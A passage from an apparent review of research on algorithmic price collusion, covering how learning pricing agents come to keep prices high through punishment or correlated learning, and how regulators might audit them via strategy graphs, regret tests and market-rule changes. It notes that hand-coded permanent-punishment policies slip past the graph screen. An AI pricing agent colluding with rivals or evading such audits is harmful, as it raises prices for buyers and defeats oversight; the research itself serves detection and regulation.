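Forcing B to cut its price as well would expose this pair, because B would not be punished. One-sided pairs can't have been common among Calvano and colleagues' sellers. In such a pair, the forced cut would fall on the unpunished seller about half the time and would be profitable, but fewer than 5% of all forced cuts were profitable. So at most about a tenth of the sessions could have had one-sided pairs.

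### Slow learning and failed learning

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profits earned after period 165 add less than 0.1% to the present value of a seller's profits. The sellers take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, so the gains from collusion add almost nothing to the present value they are meant to maximize. During the first 165 periods, they price almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random pricing would earn about 22% less than competitive pricing.

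Exploration causes much of the delay. In the two-price version of the market, den Boer and colleagues show that the forgiving policy (high after matching prices, low after different ones) can't be an equilibrium until the sellers experiment less than about 29% of the time. By then, sellers that have learned to charge the low price return to high prices only if both happen to try the high price in the same period. Both must also learn to charge it at about the same time, or one will undercut the other and undo what the other has learned.

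One reply is that the owner may be far more patient than the program's δ setting of 0.95 implies. When den Boer and colleagues tried values closer to 1, the share of pairs in the two-price market that learned a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero. The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* still concludes that Q-learning finds such equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to the firm.

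Calvano and colleagues answer that profits begin to rise well before the policies settle, that financial markets trade so fast that millions of periods can pass within days, and that firms can train their programs in simulation. Of these, only simulation helps an ordinary shop much. A shop that changed its price every 15 minutes would need about 24 years to get through 850,000 periods.

Other critics accept that prices end up high but doubt that collusion is the reason. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that trade stored energy from batteries, and argue that seemingly collusive results could come from poor exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. Suppose that the last few times a bookseller tried a price of 8, its rival happened to be trying 8 too. The bookseller earned 2 each time, recorded a low value for cutting its price, and then stopped experimenting.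 It now charges 12 without any threat from its rival, because it never found out that a cut would earn 6.

The cause of high prices affects what a rule could do. If they come from poor exploration, a regulator could change how programs learn, and Abada and Lambin find that intervening during learning can bring prices down. Better programs might also solve the problem without a regulator. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. If high prices come from punishment, a more capable rival has less to gain, because cutting its price costs it money.

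The evidence suggests that both causes are at work. In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. In an earlier version of that paper, they maintain that programs which explore at random, as theirs do, learn genuine collusion. Their forced-cut results support this for most of the sessions, and so does another check. In the main setting, they calculated how much each trained seller could have gained by switching to the best possible policy against its rival. The average was 0.2%, and in about half of the sessions neither seller could have gained anything. A seller that kept its price high by mistake could have gained more by switching.

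The mistakes look much more common in the two-price market. Den Boer and colleagues found that 41% of pairs learned the forgiving policy, 2% learned the unforgiving one, and 53% ended with policies that weren't an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of the high pricing wasn't supported by a collusive equilibrium.

### Pairing sellers that trained apart

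Training in simulation solves the speed problem only if a policy learned with one partner still works with another. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing sellers trained in different sessions, which is called *rematching*. The Collusion Index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the sellers kept learning, without further random experiments, the index rose again. They settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at somewhat lower profits than before.

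Eschenbaum and Zahn reached a similar result in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* and emphasized it more. When they moved trained sellers to new environments, collusion consistently broke down and prices tended towards the competitive level. Further learning restored collusion, but only in the environment where that learning took place.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) repeated the comparison with policies that couldn't change. Pairs that had trained together scored 0.65 on average, and 500 rematched pairs scored 0.14.

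A seller's policy therefore seems to fit one particular partner. It sets high prices in the situations that its old partner's policy used to produce, and a new partner's policy produces different ones. If two firms each trained a pricing program privately, there would then be little risk of collusion on the first day, but programs that had trained against each other, perhaps because one supplier sold to both firms, could collude at once.

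Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose programs that learn to collude with rivals they had not trained with, and whether this could happen quickly enough to matter. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them by how well they had colluded in training and how well they held up against a rival that exploits them. Each firm chose a type of policy and how fast the policy would keep learning. The researchers then paired policies that had not trained together, let them play 10,000 rounds (about three months if prices change every 15 minutes), and looked for equilibria in the firms' choices.

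When both firms had costs of 1, in one equilibrium they both chose policies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, and let those policies learn fast. They reached an index of about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the firms chose at random among three options and reached about 0.50.

| Sellers | Who they face | Collusion Index |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, after training | Training partner | 0.85 |
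| Calvano and colleagues, just after rematching | Stranger | About 0.20 |
| Eschenbaum and Meylahn, fixed policies | Training partner | 0.65 |
| Eschenbaum and Meylahn, fixed policies | Stranger | 0.14 |
| Luo and colleagues, equal costs, after 10,000 rounds of learning | Stranger | About 0.70 or 0.50, depending on the equilibrium |

These results are compatible. Collusion breaks down when programs that have not trained together meet, but it can return within months if both keep learning and their owners chose them with that in mind. This collusion is fragile, however. It did not last when one seller had costs of 1 and the other 0.8, because the lower-cost seller had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found a high index with much larger cost differences, but their firms could not choose their programs. The figure of 0.70 also depends on optimistic initial Q-values,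 set as if collusion were achievable. When firms could also choose more pessimistic starting values, they did, and the index was lower.

Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of *credible* threats among the trained pairs. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be the punisher's best choice when the time came. Calvano and colleagues likewise report that their sellers very rarely had an optimal response to every situation. This makes little difference for a rule against punishment, because a program that will retaliate deters price cuts even if retaliating is against its interest. But the threat is less durable if the program keeps learning, because it may learn that punishing isn't its best choice.

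Sellers that had trained together could score above 0.80 with little or no adaptation. Luo and colleagues suggest that this could help identify prior coordination. Programs that have not trained together should need time to adjust to each other, so two that charge high prices from the start and hardly change their policies are worth investigating.

### Reading the policies as a graph

A forced cut tests one departure from the usual prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method examines all of them together. Their auditor can ask each seller's program what it would charge after any pair of past prices, while the program stays frozen so that it can't learn from the questions. The auditor doesn't need the code, the training data, the price history or an estimate of demand. The answers make up a *strategy graph*:

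1. Draw a point for every possible pair of last period's prices.
2. Ask both programs what they would charge next in that situation.
3. Draw an arrow from the point to the pair of prices they give.

Every point has exactly one outgoing arrow, so every path eventually reaches either a point that leads to itself or a repeating cycle of points. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this point or cycle the *attractor*. If a graph has separate pieces, each with its own attractor, they measure only the largest piece.

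They looked for signs of collusion in a market with three prices, low (the competitive price), middle and high (the monopoly price), which gives nine points. It has 101 known equilibria. Two of their measures work as follows:

*Attractor in-degree* counts the arrows that lead directly into the attractor, including those that start in it. For a cycle, it is the average across the cycle's points. Competitive sellers can go straight to the low price from anywhere, but colluding sellers usually pass through a punishment first.

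*Maximum betweenness* measures bottlenecks on the way to the attractor. For each point outside the attractor, the auditor counts that point plus every other point whose path to the attractor runs through it, then takes the highest count. A high count suggests that many different departures lead to the same punishment.

The table applies both measures to three pairs of policies:

| | Always low | Punish once, then forgive | Punish forever |
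|---|---|---|---|
| After both charged the high price | Both low | Both high | Both high |
| After both charged the low price | Both low | Both high | Both low |
| After any of the other seven pairs | Both low | Both low | Both low |
| **Attractor in-degree** | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| **Maximum betweenness** | 1 | 8 | 1 |

In the forgiving pair, only the high-price point and the low-price point lead directly to the attractor. The other seven reach it through the low-price point, so the low-price point has a count of 8.

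The measures capture how sellers respond to past prices, but not how high the prices are. Two sellers that always charge the high price, whatever happened before, produce a graph with the same shape as two that always charge the low one. Other tests are therefore needed to detect high prices that are not sustained by punishment.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices. They varied δ from 0.1 to 0.95 to get both competitive and collusive pairs, because at 0.95 no pair priced competitively. Across all the pairs, the Collusion Index had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, 0.57 with the average number of steps to the attractor, and −0.67 with attractor in-degree. Among the pairs with δ = 0.95 and an index above 0.8, the median bottleneck lay on 223 of a possible 224 paths.

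Part of the overall correlation comes from comparing patient sellers with short-sighted ones. But patience can't explain all of it, since the correlation for betweenness was 0.73 among pairs that all had δ = 0.95. A second learning algorithm gave similar results for betweenness and a weaker correlation (−0.41) for in-degree. Still, a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in the index, so many individual pairs would look more or less collusive than they are.

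Rematched pairs are one source of such errors. Among these pairs alone, betweenness had almost no correlation with the index (0.06). Each pair's policies still contained bottlenecks from their earlier partnerships, averaging 89 of a possible 224 paths, although the sellers were now mostly competing. An authority that relied on betweenness might accuse two firms whose programs had colluded only with other partners.

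Ordinary competition can also create a bottleneck. In the market from the previous section, each seller's best price is 4 plus half of its rival's. Suppose the sellers can charge 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12, and each picks its best reply to the rival's last price, rounded down. From high prices, they gradually step down to 8. Only 4 of the 25 points lead directly to the attractor, and one point lies on 9 of the 24 paths, even though neither seller punishes the other. Eschenbaum and Meylahn acknowledge that a bottleneck can have innocent causes, and they propose the measures as a screen to help an authority decide where to look.

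The "punish forever" column shows a more serious gap. Both sellers charge the high price until one of them cuts, so a buyer would see monopoly prices every week. But in the graph, the high-price point isn't connected to any other point. The other eight points form the largest piece. They all lead to low prices, and the piece's measures look competitive. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn class as competitive, 27 contain a permanent punishment. Both they and Calvano and colleagues found that learned policies rarely contain one. But a programmer could write a policy that punishes forever in a few lines of code, so the screen is weakest against deliberate collusion.

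If the auditor also knows which prices the points stand for, they can use the graph to simulate a forced price cut by starting at a high-price attractor, changing one seller's price, and following the arrows. For the unforgiving pair, the arrows lead to low prices and never return to high ones. The auditor can repeat this for every attractor, every size of cut and both sellers without running the market. Doing so would also expose den Boer and colleagues' one-sided pair. But the auditor again needs an estimate of demand to work out whether a cut would have been profitable.

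The method also assumes that the auditor can query the program in every situation. With 15 prices, three sellers and two periods of memory, there are about 11 million situations, and real programs may also respond to stock, time of day or other information that the auditor doesn't have. Programs that randomise would need several arrows from each point in the graph. If a program keeps learning, the graph describes its behaviour only on the day of the audit. The authority would also have to verify that the firm had handed over the version it uses in the market. It would need both sellers' policies, because the graph describes the pair. The regret tests in a later section can examine one seller alone.

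## Training experiments that cut the link between agents

A seller that never sees its rival's price can't punish the rival for cutting it, so it can't learn policies like the ones Calvano and colleagues' programs learned. The economists Brown and MacKay have recommended that regulators prohibit pricing programs that respond to competitors' prices. Experiments that hide competitors' prices from sellers have had mixed results. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) simulated markets with three or five sellers and found that hiding these prices changed prices and profits little. In other experiments prices fell to the competitive level, and much depended on how the sellers tried out different prices.

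### Sellers that see only their own profit

A *bandit* algorithm chooses repeatedly among fixed options and learns only from the payoff of the option it chose. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) had pairs of bandits play a repeated *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game with the same structure as the book market. Each bandit records its average profit at each price. It receives no information about its rival's prices or even its rival's existence.

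Let *h* be the share of A's weeks at 12 in which B also charged 12, and *l* the share of A's weeks at 8 in which B also charged 8. Then:

A's average profit at 12 = 4h + 1(1 − h) = 1 + 3h

A's average profit at 8 = 2l + 6(1 − l) = 6 − 4l

The high price looks better to A if 3h + 4l is above 5. Douglas and colleagues call these shares *synchronicity*. If each seller sets a price by tossing a coin every week, each share is about one half and the sum is 3.5, so both learn to charge 8. If their prices always match, the sum is 7 and both learn to charge 12. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in any Prisoner's Dilemma, the high price can look better to either seller only if the sellers' prices are positively correlated.

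Some bandits are deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same choice. If both sellers run the same deterministic program, they start with the same empty history and pick the same price. They then earn the same profit, so their histories and prices match every week. Each earns 2 when both charge 8 and 4 when both charge 12. Because they always cut their prices together, neither ever earns the 6 that comes from undercutting, and both always end up preferring the high price.

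A random start may not prevent this. The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm takes the average earnings at each price, adds a bonus that shrinks the more often it tries that price, and picks the price with the highest total. Suppose two UCB sellers choose their first price by coin toss, and A gets 8 while B gets 12. A earns 6 and B earns 1. In week two each tries the other price, so A earns 1 and B earns 6. Both have now earned 6 at the low price and 1 at the high one, and since the algorithm ignores the order in which this happened, they choose the same price every week from then on. They start by charging 8, which earns each of them only 2 and lowers the average for 8. Eventually the bonus makes both try 12 in the same week, and each earns 4. Douglas and colleagues prove that if the bonus is large enough, such pairs always come to prefer the high price.

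Randomness that never stops does prevent it. An *epsilon-greedy* seller picks a price at random with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the best average. Suppose ε is 0.1 and both sellers currently prefer 12. Each then independently charges 8 in about 5% of weeks. A's average approaches 3.85 at 12 and 5.8 at 8, so A switches to 8, and B does the same. Once both prefer 8, they average 2.2 there and 1.15 at 12, so neither goes back to preferring 12.

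The sellers' experiments also have to be independent of each other. Douglas and colleagues construct two programs that charge the high price with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones. Both randomise forever, but their prices are correlated because both depend on whether the round is even or odd, and with some payoffs both learn that the high price is better.

A firm has a reason to avoid permanent randomness, which would make its program keep trying prices it has already found to be worse. Many algorithms therefore experiment less as they learn, and then the outcome varies. One type charges random prices for a set period and then commits to whichever price did better. For the book market, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues gives a chance of about 1% that both sellers commit to 12 after fifty weeks of experiments.

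Longer experimentation doesn't always help. If ε shrinks gradually, the sellers tend to settle on 8 at first, which moves their average earnings at that price towards 2. They return to 12 if 1 + 3*h* is above 2, which means *h* must exceed one third. When ε shrinks slowly, *h* tends to be about one quarter, so the book market would usually stay competitive. But if two sellers charging 12 earned 5.5 each instead of 4, the threshold for *h* would be about 0.22, and they would usually end up at 12. An inspector who saw them competing in the first few months could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

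The proof for deterministic sellers requires the programs to be identical. Douglas and colleagues also simulated UCB sellers with different exploration settings, and 41.3% of 73,000 games ended with both sellers preferring the high price. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of games ended this way. Small changes in the settings or payoffs could switch the result, with no obvious pattern.

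In all of these cases, the sellers go wrong by comparing different weeks. A seller that calculated what 8 would have earned in the weeks when it charged 12 would get 6, more than the 4 it received. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a broad class of learners that almost never end up choosing an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the rival does. In the book market, such learners would rule out 12 without seeing any of the rival's prices.

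The forced-cut test would miss this kind of high pricing. Suppose A and B have always charged the same price, 12 for a hundred weeks and 8 for five, and A's average earnings are 4 at 12 and 2 at 8. If an inspector forces A to charge 8 once while B stays at 12, A's average at 8 rises to about 2.7. Both sellers then charge 12 again, and the inspector sees no retaliation. But after six forced cuts, A's average at 8 is about 4.2, and A starts cutting its price unprompted (ignoring any exploration bonus). If B punished price cuts, the same six cuts would teach A that cutting doesn't pay. Repeating the forced cut while the program keeps learning could distinguish a seller facing a threat from one that hasn't learned how much it could earn by undercutting.

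### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Many firms instead estimate how their sales respond to their own price, then charge the price that the estimate suggests is most profitable. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such a seller *oblivious* if its estimate leaves out competitors' prices and *informed* if it includes them.

In one of their examples, each of two sellers faces this demand:

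sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price + noise

Each seller maximises its own revenue, which gives a competitive price of about 1.56. The collusive price, which maximises their joint revenue, is about 2.08. Suppose both sellers are oblivious. If their past prices are uncorrelated, each correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by one unit. But if their prices have always moved together, each estimates a loss of only 0.6, because the rival's matching increase added back 0.4. Each seller then estimates its demand as 2.5 − 0.6 × price and sets the collusive price of 2.08, which maximises revenue under that estimate.

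Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that prices can become correlated even if sellers experiment independently. Suppose two sellers first try random prices averaging 1.00. Each then estimates that its best price is about 1.45, so both raise their prices at about the same time. Their records now contain weeks when both prices were low and weeks when both were higher, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Both sellers then raise their prices again, and the correlation persists.

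If all the sellers experiment around the same average price with very little variation, the final price depends on that average. If the average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, the sellers stay at it. If it is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, they end up at the monopoly price. In Wu and Zeevi's example, sellers that began around 1.80 would stay there, while sellers that began around 1.00 would eventually charge 2.08. A regulator who insisted on low introductory prices could therefore raise the final price.

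Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level whenever the sellers' starting averages are on the same side of that level and similar enough, even if they aren't identical. For two sellers, at least a quarter of possible pairs of starting averages meet this condition. In simulations based on Boston's rental market, with varied apartments and renters, prices also rose above the competitive benchmark. The effect was strongest when landlords started with similar rents on the same side of the benchmark.

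Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers keep experimenting after the initial phase. If they experiment less and less, so that the total amount of experimentation grows more slowly than time, their prices settle at levels that depend on chance. In three simulated runs of the same market, one ended close to the competitive price, one close to the collusive price, and one in between. If the sellers experiment at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level.

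| Sellers that ignore rivals' prices | Do they keep experimenting at random? | Where prices end up |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same deterministic bandit | No | High |
| UCB bandits with different settings | No | High in 41.3% of simulated games |
| Bandits with fading randomness | Less and less | High or competitive, depending on payoffs and chance |
| Epsilon-greedy bandits | Yes, at a constant rate | Competitive |
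| Demand estimators that experiment once | No | Above competitive if they start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price |
| Demand estimators with fading experiments | Less and less | Varies from run to run |
| Demand estimators with constant experiments | Yes, at a constant rate | Competitive |

Hiding rivals' prices therefore keeps prices competitive only when combined with another safeguard. Permanent, independent experimentation works for both kinds of seller in the table, and a regulator could require it. But the firms would bear the cost, and the guarantee applies to the long run, which may take a very long time to reach for a shop that changes its prices weekly.

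### Updating prices at different times

Sellers can also end up coordinating because they change their prices at the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), each seller changes its price at random times, and when one does, the other does too with probability *q*. The updates always coincide if *q* is 1 and almost never if it is 0. The sellers use Q-learning in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used.

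In the first experiment, the sellers had no information about past prices. The Collusion Index rose with *q* and was close to the competitive level when *q* was 0.

To see why, suppose two sellers can each charge 8 or 12. While both charge 12, occasionally trying 8 pays well, so both switch to 8. They then earn less, and the value each places on 8 falls below its value for 12 at about the same time, so both go back up. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) had earlier called this link "spontaneous coupling". Without simultaneous updates, the first seller to return to 12 finds its rival still charging 8, earns little, and goes back down. Conjeaud and colleagues confirmed this by running two sellers with simultaneous updates for 100,000 rounds and then separating their updates, after which the sellers charged the low price most of the time.

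These sellers experimented at a constant rate, which guarantees competition in Douglas and colleagues' model. The outcomes probably differ because the sellers weight past results differently. Douglas and colleagues' bandits average over their entire history, so random experiments eventually reveal which price is better. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives old results less and less weight, so it can keep repeating the same cycle.

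Conjeaud and colleagues then let the sellers see their rivals' prices, in two versions of the experiment. In the first, sellers saw the rival's current price. They colluded strongly even when their updates never coincided, and they still punished price cuts. In the second, sellers saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, and they rarely learned to punish price cuts unless *q* was high. Each value of *q* had only ten runs, but the difference between the two versions was large.

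On this evidence, Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms publish averages over time instead of competitors' current prices. They also criticise FuelWatch, a Western Australian scheme that has required petrol stations to change prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. Most academic studies link the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices transparent without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition improved. The comparison is suggestive, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

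Staggered updates may do less to restrain demand estimators. Two estimators' prices become correlated because they drift in the same direction over a long period, which can happen even if they never change on the same day. Baek and colleagues also cite research by Lin and Sarıtaç in which prices can rise above the competitive level because some sellers respond faster than others.

### Refusing to read meanings into moves

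Sellers who can see each other's prices might use them to send messages. Two firms could come to treat a price ending in 7 as a proposal to charge more next week. The digit has no effect on demand, so it works as a message only if both sides interpret it the same way. Researchers in multi-agent learning call such an arbitrary shared meaning a *convention*.

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues designed a way to train agents not to rely on conventions, so that they could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They tested the agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. A hint such as "these two cards are red" carries literal information, but experienced partners may also agree that it means "play the leftmost one now".

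In ordinary training, an agent learns what its partner's moves usually indicate, including any conventions that develop. An off-belief agent interprets past moves differently:

1. It assumes that its partner chose every past move by some fixed policy, such as picking at random.
2. From the moves and their visible results, it works out which hidden cards are possible and how likely each is.
3. It chooses the move that would be best from there, assuming that everyone plays well from now on and interprets moves in the same way.

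A random player's hint about red cards reveals only which cards are red, so the agent can't learn to treat the hint as a signal to play the leftmost one. The trainer can then repeat the procedure with the trained policy in place of the random one, which lets agents draw further conclusions from each other's moves in a controlled way.

In Hanabi, the first round of this training produced agents that scored about 21 out of 25, and repeating it raised the score to about 24. Agents from separate training runs did nearly as well together as with their own training partners. Agents trained with an earlier method had scored about 24 with their training partners but less than 3 with agents from other runs. Calvano and colleagues' sellers similarly lost most of their collusion when rematched. The newer method relies on a learned model of the hidden cards, which can be inaccurate in situations that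 rarely came up in training. *Off-Team Learning* (2022), by Brandon Cui and colleagues, addresses this weakness.

For sellers, the method would remove only part of the dependence that a rule against collusion targets. A seller trained this way would ignore the price ending in 7, since a random price could end in 7 too. It could still use a rival's price to estimate demand. But punishment would still work without a convention, because cutting the price to 8 costs the other seller money however anyone interprets it. The third step also assumes a team with a shared score. A version for competitors would need a different assumption about what the others will do next, and a seller that expected retaliation would still keep its price high.

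### Changing the market's rules

A platform can also change what sellers earn from a price cut without changing their programs. Online marketplaces often have a "buy box", the part of a product page that promotes one seller's offer. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find buy box rules that prevent learning sellers from colluding. The platform sets a rule, the sellers learn to price under it, and the platform adjusts the rule to benefit consumers. The rules still worked well with sellers that behaved differently from those in training or had costs outside the training range.

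In the book market, such a rule could have the platform show customers only the seller that cuts its price first, even if the other matches the cut. If A cuts to 8 while B charges 12, A earns at least 6 that week. If B then retaliates with 8, A keeps the customers that the two would otherwise have shared, so it earns 4 a week from then on. A earned the same amount before the cut, so B's threat no longer deters it, however patient A is. The drawback is that customers see only one seller, which matters more if the sellers' products differ.

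*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general framework for such changes. It covers games in which agents act repeatedly with incomplete information, and it aims to prevent collusion by changing the game, for example the available actions, the observations or the rewards. Foxabbott and colleagues report theoretical and experimental evidence that three interventions were effective, though Hammond and colleagues point out that they considered only a few interventions in toy games. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) changes the rewards to discourage Q-learning sellers from retaliating. That wouldn't help with bandit algorithms that charge high prices without threatening retaliation.

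Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion compares two sets of policies:

- The new policies are *weakly collusive* relative to the old ones if every colluder gains and every victim loses.
- They are *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both the old and the new policies are Nash equilibria.

Collusion requires at least two colluders and one victim, so a model of the book market must include the buyers. Two sellers who always charge 12 are weakly collusive compared with two who always charge 8, because they earn more and the buyers pay more. They are not strongly collusive, because always charging 12 isn't an equilibrium. Two patient sellers who both follow the unforgiving policy are strongly collusive.

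The weak version depends heavily on what the new policies are compared with. For example, after a price war in which both sellers charge less than 8 and earn almost nothing, a return to the competitive price benefits the sellers and costs the buyers more, so it counts as weak collusion. The strong version usually avoids this problem because it also requires the price war to be an equilibrium.

The definition doesn't require secrecy or intention, since the harm is the same without them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that the definition still assumes each agent has known interests, which AI systems may not have, and that it doesn't require communication. The paper's alternative definition requires that the agents communicated, which can include observing each other's past actions, and that they would not have taken the harmful action without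 communicating. In practice, the paper drops the second requirement, because checking it would mean rerunning events without the communication.

### Whether sellers can collude without seeing each other

The two copies of a deterministic bandit can keep prices high without seeing each other's prices. Informed sellers watch every price and set their own based on what they predict their rivals will charge next, so they would fail any noninterference test. Yet when all the sellers in Wu and Zeevi's market are informed, prices converge to the competitive level. A rule against seeing or using rivals' prices would therefore permit the bandits but forbid the informed sellers.

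Many researchers don't regard the bandits' high prices as collusion. Conjeaud and colleagues call the equivalent result for their Q-learners "spurious" collusion, a term they take from Calvano and colleagues, and Douglas and colleagues describe "seemingly collusive" outcomes. No seller threatens another or offers it anything, and each would cut its price if it knew what a cut would earn. Douglas and colleagues add that their sellers show none of several plus factors that US courts look for, such as attempts to communicate.

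The opposing view is that buyers pay 12 in either case. Foxabbott and colleagues leave intention out of their definition for this reason. Douglas and colleagues warn that neither hiding rivals' prices nor penalising retaliation will fully prevent such outcomes.

The first view seems right about blame. The bandits affect each other only through their own profits, which any seller that learns must observe, and through the program they happen to share. A seller who bought the program without knowing what its rival used has done nothing that an independence requirement could sensibly forbid. The case is different for a supplier that sells the same deterministic program to competitors because it knows their prices will rise together.

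The harm is still a good reason to regulate how sellers learn. A regulator could require sellers to run independent random experiments or stagger their price changes without accusing anyone of collusion. These measures would not stop sellers that observe current prices and punish price cuts, so the regulator would also need a rule against punishment.

Firms may also have their own reasons to abandon oblivious pricing. Wu and Zeevi find that in a market with both informed and oblivious sellers, the informed ones earn the competitive revenue and the oblivious ones earn less. Every seller is therefore better off becoming informed, and as soon as one does, prices converge to the competitive level. This result assumes that sellers choose the best price for the coming period without considering how rivals will react later, so it doesn't cover sellers that learn to punish. But where high prices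 come only from sellers ignoring each other, a ban on using competitors' prices would stop sellers from making the change that lowers prices.

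## Auditing one seller by its regret

A regulator could let sellers use whatever information they like, and check only whether each one priced well for itself. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes such a rule. A seller complies if its prices were close to the most profitable ones available, given what its rivals were charging at the time, and the auditor needs only that seller's records to check this. Two sellers who keep prices high by threatening each other break the rule, because each passes up the profit from undercutting.

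### A rule that a seller can meet alone

Collusion takes at least two sellers, but a prohibition on it has to specify what each one must do. Hartline and colleagues therefore want a condition that a seller can meet whatever the others do. A seller can always look for its best reply to the market, even when the other sellers are colluding.

The condition also has to allow for common causes. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week, when demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues don't count that as collusion. They also hold that a seller who makes the best use of what it knows is not colluding.

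"Best" here means only that the seller replies well to its rivals' prices in the same round. The auditor ignores how those rivals might have reacted later. Hartline and colleagues reject an alternative measure, *policy regret*, which compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned under a different policy if its rivals had responded to the change. Two patient booksellers who charge 12 for fear of retaliation have no policy regret, but under Hartline and colleagues' measure each has a regret of 2 a week, the amount it could have gained by undercutting. The auditor is therefore checking whether the seller disregards its rivals' reactions. Breyer thought no judge could order a seller to do this, and path-specific objectives try to train it.

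### Two kinds of regret

A seller's profit in round *t*, if it charges *p*, is

u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p)

where *c* is its cost per unit and x_t(p) is the demand it would face at that price, with its rivals' prices held at what they actually were. If the seller charged p_t in round *t*, its regret over *T* rounds can take two forms:

best-in-hindsight regret = max over q of (1/T) Σ [u_t(q) − u_t(p_t)]

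calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

*Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the seller's profit with the most it would have earned by charging a single price *q* throughout. *Calibrated regret*, also known as swap regret, instead allows a rule σ that replaces each price separately, such as changing every 12 to an 8 and leaving every 10 alone. Calibrated regret is always at least as large, because σ can also replace every price with *q*. A seller that is still learning will make mistakes, so Hartline and colleagues require only that its calibrated regret approach zero over time.

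In their example, one buyer arrives per round. The buyer values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one that leaves the larger gain after paying, or neither. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and seller 2 a cost of 0.2. If seller 1's price is no higher than seller 2's, seller 1's chance of a sale is

(1 − p₂²)/2 + p₂ − p₁

This gives the following prices and average profits per buyer:

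| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 0.50, earning 0.159 | 0.55, earning 0.114 |
| Collusive price | 0.60, earning 0.171 | 0.66, earning 0.120 |
| Best reply to the other's collusive price | 0.52, earning 0.177 | 0.56, earning 0.130 |
| Regret while colluding | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Both sellers gain by colluding, but each has regret because it could have earned more by undercutting. The regrets are small, and Seller 1's is less than 4% of its profit, so an auditor has to measure profits precisely to notice it.

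For a seller that never changes its price, the two kinds of regret are equal. They can differ when a seller has private information. Suppose seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less, and charges those buyers 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so seller 1's best-in-hindsight regret is slightly negative. But replacing every 0.66 with 0.60 would have added 0.013 per buyer, and replacing it with 0.52 would have added 0.019. Only calibrated regret reveals the collusion on the buyers charged 0.66, because in best-in-hindsight regret the gain from the discount offsets the loss from overcharging them.

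If all sellers' calibrated regret approaches zero, their combined history approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint pattern of prices in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices, given what the others tend to charge alongside it. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) prefers this standard to Nash equilibrium because algorithms can't, in general, find a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time, and because the concept doesn't allow for sellers with private information.

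A correlated equilibrium standard is enough to keep prices down for symmetric sellers in a logit market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers who minimise calibrated regret in such a market almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price. They also prove that sellers who minimise only best-in-hindsight regret can reach arbitrarily high prices if buyers must buy from one of them. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners fall outside the guarantee because they will take a lower profit now to reach a better situation later.

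### From a sales log to a verdict

The difficulty for an auditor is that a log shows what sold at the price the seller charged, and regret depends on what would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues solve this with randomness:

1. In every round, the seller's program assigns a probability to each price and draws one at random. It logs the probabilities, the price drawn and the quantity sold.
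2. The auditor estimates demand at every price. For the price drawn, the estimate is the quantity sold divided by that price's probability. For every other price, it is zero.
3. For each price *p*, the auditor works out the average gain from replacing it with each other price, keeps the best replacement, and adds up the results.
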